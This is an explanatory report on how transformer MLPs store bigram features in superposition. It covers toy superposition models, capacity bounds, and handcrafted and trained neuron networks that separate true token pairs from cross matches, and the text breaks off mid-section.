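# Superposition and interference between bigram features in transformer MLPs: why a model may suppress features it cannot cleanly separate

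## What bigram features are and why they overlap

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Most current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Good prediction often depends on combinations of tokens. A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a bigram feature is a signal inside the model that a particular pair, such as "social security", has just occurred. The possible pairs far outnumber the places a model has for such signals, so the signals share space, which researchers call superposition. This sharing causes interference, meaning that one pair can partly activate the signal for another.

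### How a transformer handles two neighbouring tokens

Researchers understand the internals of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, well because it is small and old by current standards. Its tokenizer gives most common words their own token, which includes the preceding space, and splits other strings into several tokens, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) notes that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one.

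The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. This sum starts a running total for that position. Each layer reads the total through a matrix, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Because the stream is a sum, multiplying the matrix an early component uses to write by the matrix a later one uses to read gives the effective connection between them, called a "virtual weight", even if they are many layers apart.

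Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. At the current token, each head scores that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average vectors computed from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current token. If nearly all the weight falls on the previous token, the head in effect copies that token forward.

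GPT-2's first layer has attention heads suited to this job. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found them by analysing the weights, without running any text through the model. The attention scores are higher for nearby positions and, in some heads, for tokens that belong together. In one of these heads, the three best matches for the current token "Jackson" are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

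The second part of the layer, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), treats each position separately. It consists of a wide row of neurons. A neuron multiplies each entry of the residual stream by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The total is its pre-activation, z = w·x + b. A nonlinear function then turns z into the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The activation scales an output vector, which goes back into the residual stream. (The model also rescales the stream before each part reads it; the arithmetic below leaves that out.)

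A single ReLU neuron can detect a pair of tokens. Suppose it receives 1 if the previous token is "social", another 1 if the current token is "security", and has a bias of −1. On "social security" it computes ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. With only one of the two words it computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. Without the ReLU, one word would always change the output half as much as both words together, so the neuron could not compute "and".

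### Why pairs need merging

"Social security" means a system of pensions and benefits, which one couldn't work out from "social" and "security" alone. The same is true of "hot dog" and "real estate", and of words that the tokenizer has split into pieces. Merging such tokens into a single meaning is usually called detokenization, a name that comes from the case of split words.

The clearest causal evidence on where merging happens comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026). Busigin and Pinter took words that are single tokens in Llama 2-7B, fed them in as two pieces, and compared the merged result with the model's own representation of the whole word. Some splits worked and others failed. "Po" plus "or" had a similarity of 0.91 to "poor" (1 is a perfect match), while "err" plus "or" reached only 0.48 with "error".

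They then copied the output of single components from a successful run into a failed one. When the two words shared their last piece, as "poor" and "error" do, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. When the words shared their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do, copying that attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in the previous token and the MLP combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in twelve models from eight families, though in some models it involved more layers.

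The test words all exist as single tokens, but "social security" does not. Transplanting the attention output closed 51% of the gap for split words, but only about 6% for ordinary sequences that need no merging, such as "the cat". It seems reasonable to guess that fixed expressions like "social security" behave like the split words.

### The other use of "bigram"

In language modelling, "bigram" more often refers to a prediction of the likely next token from the current token alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the part of a transformer that makes these predictions. They froze the trained model and learned a mask that switched off as many of its weights as possible while the rest still reproduced the next-token probabilities of a bigram table.

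About 10 million weights were enough to match the bigram table closely, whatever the size of the model. The surprisals from the weights kept by the mask had a correlation above 0.95 with those from the table (a surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token). In the billion-parameter Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.96. Removing these weights from the full models damaged them severely, and their generated text became repetitions of one frequent token. Removing an equally large random set of weights had almost no effect.

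A prediction of this sort differs from a bigram feature, though the two are easy to confuse because Chang and Bergen found the largest share of their weights in the first MLP, where merging can also take place. The prediction arises at "social", before "security" has appeared, and needs no information from earlier tokens. The feature arises at "security" and depends on both tokens. It records that the unit is present, and need not predict anything in particular. Later layers can use that record in whatever way proved useful in training. From here on, "bigram" refers to the pair as a unit.

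### More pairs than places

According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, the smallest model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 layers. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a guide to rebuilding the model, gives the width of each MLP as 3,072 neurons. The vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered token pairs (50,257 squared), or roughly 820,000 for every neuron in a layer.

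Most of those pairs never occur in text, so storing them would not help a model. But even if only one pair in 100,000 needed its own representation (an illustrative fraction, not a measured one), that would still be some 25,000 pairs, eight times the number of neurons in a layer and over thirty times the number of residual dimensions. In this report, a known pair is one the model represents as a unit, and an unknown pair is one it does not. An unknown pair may still be common in text. An unseen combination is a pair that never or hardly ever appears in training.

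In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. The definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing firmly to any. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a layer uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has neurons.

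The cost appears when a later component reads a feature back. In the notation of the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the hidden vector h is a sum of feature directions wᵢ, each multiplied by the strength fᵢ of its feature. Reading along wᵢ then gives

wᵢ·h = (wᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ over all other features j.

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference, which is zero only if every other active feature is orthogonal to this one.

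Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Let h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently either absent (0) or present (1). ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂ as long as at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel and both outputs are zero. If each is present 1% of the time, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. Rare features can therefore share a dimension with few errors if the readout is nonlinear. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

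Bigrams seem well suited to superposition. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, exactly one bigram ends at any given token, so two bigram features never need to be active at the same position, and the cancellation just described cannot arise between them. The difficulty is that different bigrams can share a token.

### Half matches and cross matches

If one neuron has to detect both "social security" and "real estate", the obvious design gives weight 1 to "social" and "real" as previous tokens, weight 1 to "security" and "estate" as current tokens, and a bias of −1. The post *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a neuron of this kind for athletes' names, which outputs 1 for "Babe Ruth" and also responds to "Peyton Manning".

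The table below shows what the design does with six inputs, both with the first weights and with a second set (2 for "social" and "estate", 1 for "real" and "security") and a bias of −2. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

| Input | Relation to the stored pairs | Pre-activation, equal weights | Pre-activation, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| social security | stored | 1 | 1 |
| real estate | stored | 1 | 1 |
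| social event | half match | 0 | 0 |
| airport security | half match | 0 | −1 |
| real security | cross match | 1 | 0 |
| social estate | cross match | 1 | 2 |

A half match is an input in which only one token of the pair fits. With equal weights, the bias puts the pre-activation for a half match exactly at the threshold, so the neuron stays off, but a stray contribution of 0.2 would produce a false positive, a response to a pair that is absent. Stray contributions are to be expected. Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that representing some 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions almost forces superposition in the residual stream, so the direction for "social" will overlap with those of other tokens even before pairs are considered. A bias of −1.5 would leave some margin on half matches, but it would also cut the response to the stored pairs from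 1 to 0.5.

A cross match, such as "real security", is worse because both tokens fit but come from different stored pairs. With equal weights, the neuron responds to it exactly as it does to "real estate", so changing the bias cannot separate them.

Nor can any other choice of weights remove the problem altogether. If the previous token x contributes u(x) and the current token y contributes v(y), the pre-activation is z(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + bias, and it follows that

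z(a, d) + z(c, b) = z(a, b) + z(c, d).

If both stored pairs give a positive number, the right-hand side is positive, so at least one of the two cross matches must be positive too. The choice of weights still affects how strong each cross match is. The unequal weights in the table remove the response to "real security", which appears in ordinary prose, but double the response to "social estate", which hardly anyone writes. A false positive on an unseen combination adds almost nothing to the training loss.

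The proof assumes that the previous token arrives with the same strength whatever the current token is. The heads that Kamoda and colleagues studied violate this assumption because their attention scores depend on how well the two tokens go together. If a head passes on less of "real" before "security" than before "estate", the equality in the proof no longer has to hold, and a single neuron could in principle exclude both cross matches. Several neurons with different assignments of pairs can also separate the true bigrams from the cross matches.

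### Two meanings of "suppress"

A suppressed feature can be one that the model never learned. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the networks represented the two most important ones and gave the other three no direction. This kind of suppression is fixed in the weights, so a bigram that the model never learned has no detector on any input.

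Suppression can also mean that the model has the detector but blocks its output on a particular input. In the example, the neuron receives some evidence from "airport security", but the negative bias offsets it and ReLU outputs zero. The same neuron still responds to "social security". A separate signal may also act as a gate, letting the detector's output through on some inputs and blocking it on others. The post *Localising recognition* (2025) conjectures that a GPT-2 neuron that responds to known pairs helps the model ignore interference from unknown ones.

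The two kinds of suppression would leave different traces. If a model avoids interference by not learning some pairs, the missing pairs should be ones that would collide with others. If it suppresses false positives instead, the pairs should be stored, and some mechanism, whether a bias, a vote among several neurons or a gate, should keep their detectors from firing on the wrong inputs. The model may do neither where the false positives fall on pairs that don't occur in text. The question is which of these happens in trained networks when there are more pairs to store than the network can keep apart, and whether any of them relies on a dedicated signal that a pair is known.

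## How many features fit: small networks trained to store more than they have room for

Nobody has a list of the features a language model should contain, so it is hard to check how many it has stored. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the features themselves. They trained very small networks on artificial data in which every input is a list of feature strengths, so the weights show directly which features a network kept and how much they overlap.

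### The toy model

An input x consists of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h with d entries and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with d rows and n columns, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b holds one bias per feature. Column i of W is the direction wᵢ that represents feature i, and the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ. Each output is therefore the sum of signal and interference from the previous section, plus a bias, with negative values set to zero.

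Training adjusts W and b to reduce the sum over features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the squared error weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ. In a language model, a feature that greatly improves prediction whenever it occurs would have high importance.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without a ReLU, the network kept the five most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the other fifteen, no matter how sparse the data was. With a ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active, but on sparser data it stored extra features, at first by pointing pairs of them in opposite directions. The most important features were the last to share dimensions.

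The ReLU makes the difference because it can remove the errors caused by overlap when only one feature is active. Every other output should then be zero. A negative overlap pushes an output below zero, and the ReLU sets it back to zero. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU do the same for small positive overlaps. If each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, two given features are both active, and can disrupt each other's outputs, with probability p², whereas the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p. As p shrinks, the loss from letting features overlap falls faster than the loss from dropping them.

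The smallest case is the earlier example of two features in one dimension, now with importances of 1 and I. Elhage and colleagues compared three settings of the weights: W = [1, 0] drops the second feature, W = [0, 1] drops the first, and W = [1, −1] stores both in opposite directions. Without a bias, one can work out the losses by hand. Dropping the second feature costs I·p/3, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. Storing both costs nothing unless both are active. Each output then falls short by the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6. Storing both therefore beats dropping the second feature when

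p < 2I / (1 + I).

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is about 0.18. A network does better to ignore the second feature when p is above that threshold and to store it when p is below. This is because p is the frequency of both features, so a higher p makes them coincide more often, and sharing increases the network's error when they coincide. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained also switched abruptly from one solution to another as they varied sparsity and importance.

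A feature in these networks can have its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or have no direction at all. In the last case, the network suppresses the feature by never learning it, whereas the negative bias suppresses the output of a detector the network has learned.

The exact boundaries depend on the set-up. Shi and colleagues describe a simpler quadratic model, which Scherlis and colleagues analysed in 2022. In that model, sharing can help only if the feature's kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. A feature that is either present or absent passes this threshold if it is present less than about 21% of the time, and almost any word or bigram is far rarer than that. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results of the original model. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries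 looked quite different with other activation functions, which matters for GPT-2 because it uses GELU instead of ReLU. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometric patterns in their small networks would.

### Five features in two dimensions

When a network was trained to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time, it arranged them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart. For unit vectors, the overlap is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for non-neighbours.

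Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. Before the bias, the five readings are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.309 also brings the two neighbours to zero, but it lowers the true reading to 0.691. The vectors in the trained networks were slightly longer than 1, which made up for this loss, but a feature with a strength below 0.309 still reads as zero.

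The next table shows the readings after the bias and the ReLU, with vectors of length 1.

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two active neighbours each raise the other's reading by 0.309, which cancels the bias, so both outputs are correct. Two active features that are not neighbours each lower the other's reading by 0.809. Each reading is then 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gains 0.309 from each and loses 0.309 to the bias, so its output of 0.309 is the only one above zero.

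A better decoder would not help here, because the information is lost before the ReLU acts. The sum of the directions for features 1 and 3 is 0.618 times the direction for feature 2, so the hidden vector is exactly the one that feature 2 alone would produce at strength 0.618.

When each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs and exactly two on about 2%. Half of the pairs are not neighbours, so this failure affects around 1% of inputs. In return, the network stores three more features than it has dimensions.

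The pentagon also has the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps for five unit vectors in a plane. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − d)/d on this sum for n unit vectors in d dimensions, counting each pair in both orders. For five features in two dimensions the bound is 7.5, which the pentagon meets exactly. A feature's share of the space is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its squared overlaps with the other features. In the pentagon, each share is 1/2.5, or two fifths of a dimension. The shares cannot add up to more than d.

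A network reads two features well together only if they are neighbours, so it matters which features it puts side by side. In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues made some features more likely to occur together. The networks placed these features at right angles where there was room, and close together where there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

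They also changed the frequency of a single feature in the pentagon. When it became more common, the other four moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the rare feature lost its direction and the other four formed two opposite pairs. Thus the network can fit more features when all of them become rarer together, but if one becomes much rarer than the rest, the network drops it.

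### Whether rare features drop out depends on training

Bigrams vary widely in frequency, so it matters what happens to the rare ones. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used nearly the same toy model with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. They made the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^α, a power law like the one that word frequencies roughly follow. They also varied weight decay, a common training term that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and in some runs reversed it to push each feature's vector towards length 1.

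The vector lengths clustered around 0 and 1, so most features were clearly either stored or dropped. With strong weight decay, the networks stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mainly the most frequent ones. With weak or reversed weight decay, they stored nearly all 1,000 features, with overlapping vectors. The data were the same in both cases, so sparsity and frequency alone did not determine whether a rare feature was stored.

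When the networks dropped features, the loss was close to the total frequency of those features times a constant for their strength, so how fast it fell with more dimensions depended on how many rare features were left. When the networks stored every feature, the loss came from overlaps between feature directions. The squared overlap between typical directions in d dimensions is about 1/d, and the loss fell at about that rate for a wide range of frequency distributions. For the same number of dimensions, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

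Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models and found that they too store nearly everything with overlaps, with a loss that falls roughly as 1/d. Shi and colleagues accept the fit as support for a connection but consider the mechanism unproven. The result also may not carry over from tokens to bigrams, because a model has to represent every token in its vocabulary but can leave out most of the possible pairs. I would therefore take it only as evidence against assuming that rare features are simply missing.

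### Capacity in hundreds of dimensions

A two-dimensional picture is a poor guide to a space with 768 dimensions, because five directions in a plane already overlap heavily, while directions chosen at random in a large space are nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this property of large spaces to show how many features fit.

Build each direction by tossing a coin for every one of its d entries, writing 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. The overlap between two such directions is an average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The probability that it exceeds some limit μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Among n directions there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the limit is below n²·exp(−dμ²/2). While that number is less than 1, a set of n directions with no overlap above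 μ must exist. This holds for n up to

exp(dμ²/4).

For d = 768 and a limit of μ = 0.3, the formula guarantees about 32 million directions. Doubling d squares this number. With d still at 768, lowering μ to 0.2 reduces the guaranteed number to about 2,200.

Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. Suppose k features are active at strength 1 and all directions are random. Each active feature adds an overlap with mean 0 and variance 1/d to the reading of an absent one. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, sums these overlaps to get approximately normal noise with variance k/d, or standard deviation √(k/d).

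With 20 active features and 768 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of √(20/768), or about 0.16. If a detector fires whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, the noise has to be 3.1 standard deviations above its mean to cause a false positive. This happens for about 970 absent features per million. The table extends the calculation to other values of k and to the 25,000 stored pairs in the previous section's example.

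| Active features | Standard deviation of the noise | False positives per million detectors | False positives among 25,000 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | practically none | practically none |
| 10 | 0.114 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.161 | 970 | 24 |
| 40 | 0.228 | 14,000 | 360 |

With 25,000 detectors, an error rate of one in a thousand produces 24 false signals per input alongside 20 true ones. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the false signals to about 2.5, but the detectors then miss more of the features that are present, about one for every nine inputs.

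Vompa checked the normal approximation with 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, covering up to 24 active features, 4,096 stored features and 512 dimensions. The approximation was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. The simulations used artificial directions, and Vompa says the link to how language models work is speculative.

These figures describe a typical input. A guarantee for every possible input costs much more, because some sets of k features have overlaps with a given detector that all point the same way. Those overlaps add up to as much as kμ, whereas random ones partly cancel and grow only with √k. To keep kμ below a fixed error, μ has to shrink in proportion to 1/k, and the number of dimensions needed grows with 1/μ². The requirements compare as follows, leaving out constants:

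| What the readout must achieve | Dimensions that suffice |
|---|---|
| A weighted sum that is accurate on a typical input | k log n |
| A weighted sum that is accurate on every input | k² log n |
| A search for the sparsest explanation, exact on every input | k log(n/k) |

Garg and colleagues proved that any readout by weighted sums needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(n/k) dimensions, so the k² is nearly unavoidable for such readouts. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU does not change this, because the result is still a cut-off on the same weighted sum. The ReLU helped with two features in one dimension by lowering the average error, but it still failed whenever both features were active, and the bound is for readouts that never fail this way. The method in the last row, searching for the sparsest explanation, takes more computation than a single neuron can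 do.

The toy model must read each feature along the same direction that it writes, which makes its readout worse than it needs to be. A transformer has separate weights for writing and reading. Garg and colleagues point out that two features may therefore have similar written directions, as long as the direction that reads each one is nearly perpendicular to the direction that writes the other. For the pentagon, if the features vary independently and by equal amounts, the formulas of Shi and colleagues show that the best separate linear readout reduces the total squared error from 7.5 to 3, in units of one feature's variance.

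The toy networks' results also appear to conflict with the exponential count above. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the number of features a network learned. In their data, every feature is active independently with the same probability, so adding features also means more are active at once, whereas the exponential count holds the number of active features, k, fixed.

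Bigrams are closer to the fixed case, because only one can end at a given token. If their directions were random, the first row of the table would apply, and stored bigrams would hardly ever set off one another's detectors. But the residual stream carries many other features at the same position, and the 20 in the example is only a guess at how many. A more serious problem is that the directions aren't random. Detectors for bigrams with a common token, such as "social security" and "airport security", share part of their input, so their overlap can be far larger than 0.036, and extra dimensions don't automatically shrink it. The toy networks also receive their features ready-made, whereas an MLP has to compute a bigram feature from two tokens.

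### When interference helps

So far interference has only done harm, partly because the features were independent, which words in real text are not. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the toy network and replaced the artificial data with text from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, excluding common function words, and cut the text into chunks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each chunk became a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which words appear in it, but not their order or how often they appear. This gave 1,621,198 chunks for training and 180,133 for validation.

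When the researchers gave a trained network an input containing only the word "Beatles", it barely reconstructed the word. On real chunks of text, however, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" was present. Of the validation chunks that contain the word, 81% gave a better reconstruction than the word alone did. Related words in the chunk, such as the surnames of the band's members, supply the missing signal through their overlaps with "Beatles".

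The same interference that helps the network detect the band's name could also cause a false positive in a chunk that discusses the band's music without naming it. The negative bias and the ReLU prevent most of these false positives, because the related words alone usually leave the total below zero.

"Christmas" is common enough to have a stronger signal of its own, but its reading in isolation is only 0.2, against a target of 1. "December" and "day" help raise it, and context again improved the reconstruction in 81% of the chunks containing the word. If a chunk mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so a calendar does not trigger a false reading. The drawback is a weak reading when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

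Prieto and colleagues explain these arrangements by how long the vectors must be. To give every feature a full-strength signal and filter out the interference, a network needs about n vectors of length 1, with a total squared length of n. If the features are strongly correlated, the network can instead store the d main patterns of co-occurrence, with a total squared length of only d. Weight decay penalises length, so it favours the shared patterns, as does a very small number of dimensions. This fits what Liu and colleagues saw. Their features were independent, so the network had no shared patterns to store instead, and under weight decay it dropped the rare features.

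A small experiment shows the change from one strategy to the other. It used twelve artificial "months", each tending to occur with its neighbours in the calendar. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as a purely linear network would. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, it gave each month its own dimension.

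Both strategies appear in the Wikipedia data. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a purely linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, where recovery meant explaining at least half of the variance. Another 4,073 words could be recovered only with the help of the ReLU. The two groups total 4,595 words, which is far more than the number of dimensions but less than half of the vocabulary.

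Some poorly reconstructed words still have meaningful directions. Words with related meanings formed clusters even when the reconstruction explained less than 30% of their variance. In a network with only 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate neighbourhoods, although the network could not yet reconstruct many of the individual terms. So a direction in the right neighbourhood is weak evidence that a network has stored a particular feature.

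Bigram features would need a different source of help from the one in this experiment. A chunk can contain both "Beatles" and "Lennon", but two bigrams cannot end at the same token, so they cannot support each other there. In a text about pensions, features for the topic might still raise the reading for "social security", but they would also raise it for a wrong pair, such as "social insecurity". None of these studies tested whether topic features help in this way.

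## A six-neuron network that tells famous names from mixed-up ones

A single neuron that stores two pairs must respond to at least one of their cross matches, but a group of neurons can reject both. The 2026 post *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* shows how, using networks small enough to check by hand. Rick and Kyle published it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post their work.

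The task is to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. Each input combines one first name and one last name from the list, and the network should answer "famous" only if they belong together. For example, "Babe Ruth" is famous but "Peyton Ruth" is not. Of the 64 possible combinations, 8 are famous and 56 are mixed up. Every name occurs in one famous combination and seven mixed-up ones, so neither the first nor the last name alone indicates whether a combination is famous. The famous names correspond to known pairs, and the mixed-up names to cross matches.

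### Adding up votes

The first design is additive and has six ReLU neurons. Each neuron is assigned four athletes, with a weight of 1 for each of their first and last names and a bias of −1. Each athlete's name activates three neurons: 1, 2 and 3 for Babe Ruth, 1, 3 and 5 for Peyton Manning, and 4, 5 and 6 for Michael Jordan. Each active neuron outputs 1. The network adds up the six outputs, subtracts 2.5 and classifies the name as famous if the result is above zero, so a name must activate at least three neurons.

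The table shows the pre-activations for three inputs, before the ReLU.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 | Votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

Neurons 1 and 3 help detect both Manning and Ruth, so they also fire for "Peyton Ruth". These are the only two false positives, and the threshold keeps them from affecting the answer.

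The choice of neurons follows a binary code in which each athlete has a different three-digit number, such as 000 for Babe Ruth, 010 for Peyton Manning and 111 for Michael Jordan. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 stand for a zero in the first, second and third digit, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 stand for a one in those digits. A neuron fires only if the first name and the last name both have that value in that digit. The number of votes therefore equals the number of digits on which the two names agree, which is three only when they belong to the same athlete.

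Each digit needs two neurons so that the athletes all get the same number of votes. With neurons 1, 2 and 3 alone, Babe Ruth would get three votes and Michael Jordan none, so no single threshold would work for both.

Of the 56 mixed-up names, 24 get two votes, 24 get one and 8 get none. Rick and Kyle suggest this spread may help explain how larger models can be wrong with different degrees of confidence.

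Every extra digit doubles the number of possible codes and adds two neurons. Four athletes need two digits and four neurons, which is no better than one neuron per athlete. Eight athletes need three digits and six neurons, and 64 athletes need six digits and 12 neurons, with a threshold of 5.5 votes. This code reduces only the number of neurons. Each of the 128 first and last names still needs its own set of weights, so the stored information grows with the number of athletes.

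### Cancelling scores

The second design is subtractive and needs only two neurons. It gives each first name a different score and the matching last name the opposite score. One neuron computes the ReLU of the sum of the two scores, and the other computes the ReLU of the negative of that sum. Both outputs count as evidence against "famous".

| Input | Sum of scores | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
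|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 | 2 | not famous |

The first and last names of a famous athlete cancel exactly, so neither neuron activates. Any other combination leaves a remainder, which activates one neuron if positive and the other if negative. As long as no two athletes share a first or last name, two neurons can in principle handle a list of any length. An earlier idealised construction by Gurnee and colleagues also fits any number of features into two dimensions.

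In practice, the scores must be precise. With more athletes, more scores must fit into the same range, so the smallest remainder becomes tiny compared with the largest weight. The additive design avoids this because it compares the codes one digit at a time.

The next table compares the two designs when other features add a stray amount to each neuron's pre-activation. It gives the smallest size at which these stray amounts can change an answer, as a percentage of the largest weight from any name. For the subtractive design, the calculation uses scores spaced one apart and centred on zero, and sets the threshold for "famous" halfway between remainders of 0 and 1.

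| Athletes | Neurons, additive | Stray amount, additive | Neurons, subtractive | Stray amount, subtractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 12.5% | 2 | 7.1% |
| 64 | 12 | 7.1% | 2 | 0.8% |
| 1,024 | 20 | 4.5% | 2 | 0.05% |

The first entry comes from "Peyton Ruth". Four of its six neurons are at or above their threshold, so interference of 0.125 in each raises the total from 2 to the limit of 2.5. With eight athletes, the two designs tolerate fairly similar amounts of interference. With 1,024, the subtractive design tolerates almost none, although its answers are still correct when there is no interference. The two-neuron solution therefore looks less practical in a language model than it does in theory.

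Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2022), in *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights*, studied the same trade-off in circuit theory. They looked at how to check whether two binary numbers are equal, which is what both name networks do with their codes. A single weighted sum that is zero only for equal numbers needs weights that grow exponentially with the number of digits. For eight digits, the usual weights run from 1 to 128. Kilic and colleagues constructed four sums that together make the same check with weights of −1, 0 and 1.

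Their result suggests designs between the two extremes. For 256 athletes, who can be told apart with eight digits, the additive design would use 16 neurons and the subtractive design two. A network based on the four sums would use eight neurons, one for each sign of each sum, and its scores would span at most eight values instead of 256.

### What training produced

Rick and Kyle then trained a six-neuron network on the eight names, expecting it to have just enough room for their additive design. It learned a mixture in which a couple of neurons gave evidence for famous names, as in the additive design, and others formed pairs that gave evidence against mixed-up names by cancelling scores. The researchers had not anticipated these pairs, and they built the pure two-neuron version only after finding them in this network.

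They also trained networks with only two neurons, using LeakyReLU, a version of ReLU that lets a small fraction of each negative value through. The method still works with this leak, because the two outputs add up to zero only when the scores cancel. Training reliably found the solution when the neurons started with negative scores. Otherwise, it could get stuck in a worse solution and needed help, such as a steeply falling learning rate or the randomness of training on small batches.

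To test how stable the solution was, the researchers added random noise to every learned parameter, in proportion to its size. Noise of about 10% was enough to lower the accuracy, but further training restored a perfect score. Recovery became harder as the noise increased. The evenly spaced scores from the table above would fail at about the same noise level. The largest score is 3.5, and 10% noise on both halves of that athlete's name typically leaves a remainder of about 0.5, the limit for "famous". The trained scores may not have been evenly spaced, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

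The six-neuron result is good evidence that training can produce a veto on unknown pairs without anyone building it in. But the post describes a single mixed solution, so it does not show how often training would produce one. The task also rewarded the veto directly, because the network had to reject 56 of the 64 combinations as mixed-up names, and a language model gets little such reward from ordinary text.

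### Which athlete it was

The two designs give the same answers, but they make different information available to later components. In the additive network, the active neurons form the athlete's code. A later component could add the activations of neurons 1, 3 and 5, subtract 2.5 and get a positive result only for "Peyton Manning". It could then supply facts about him, such as his sport.

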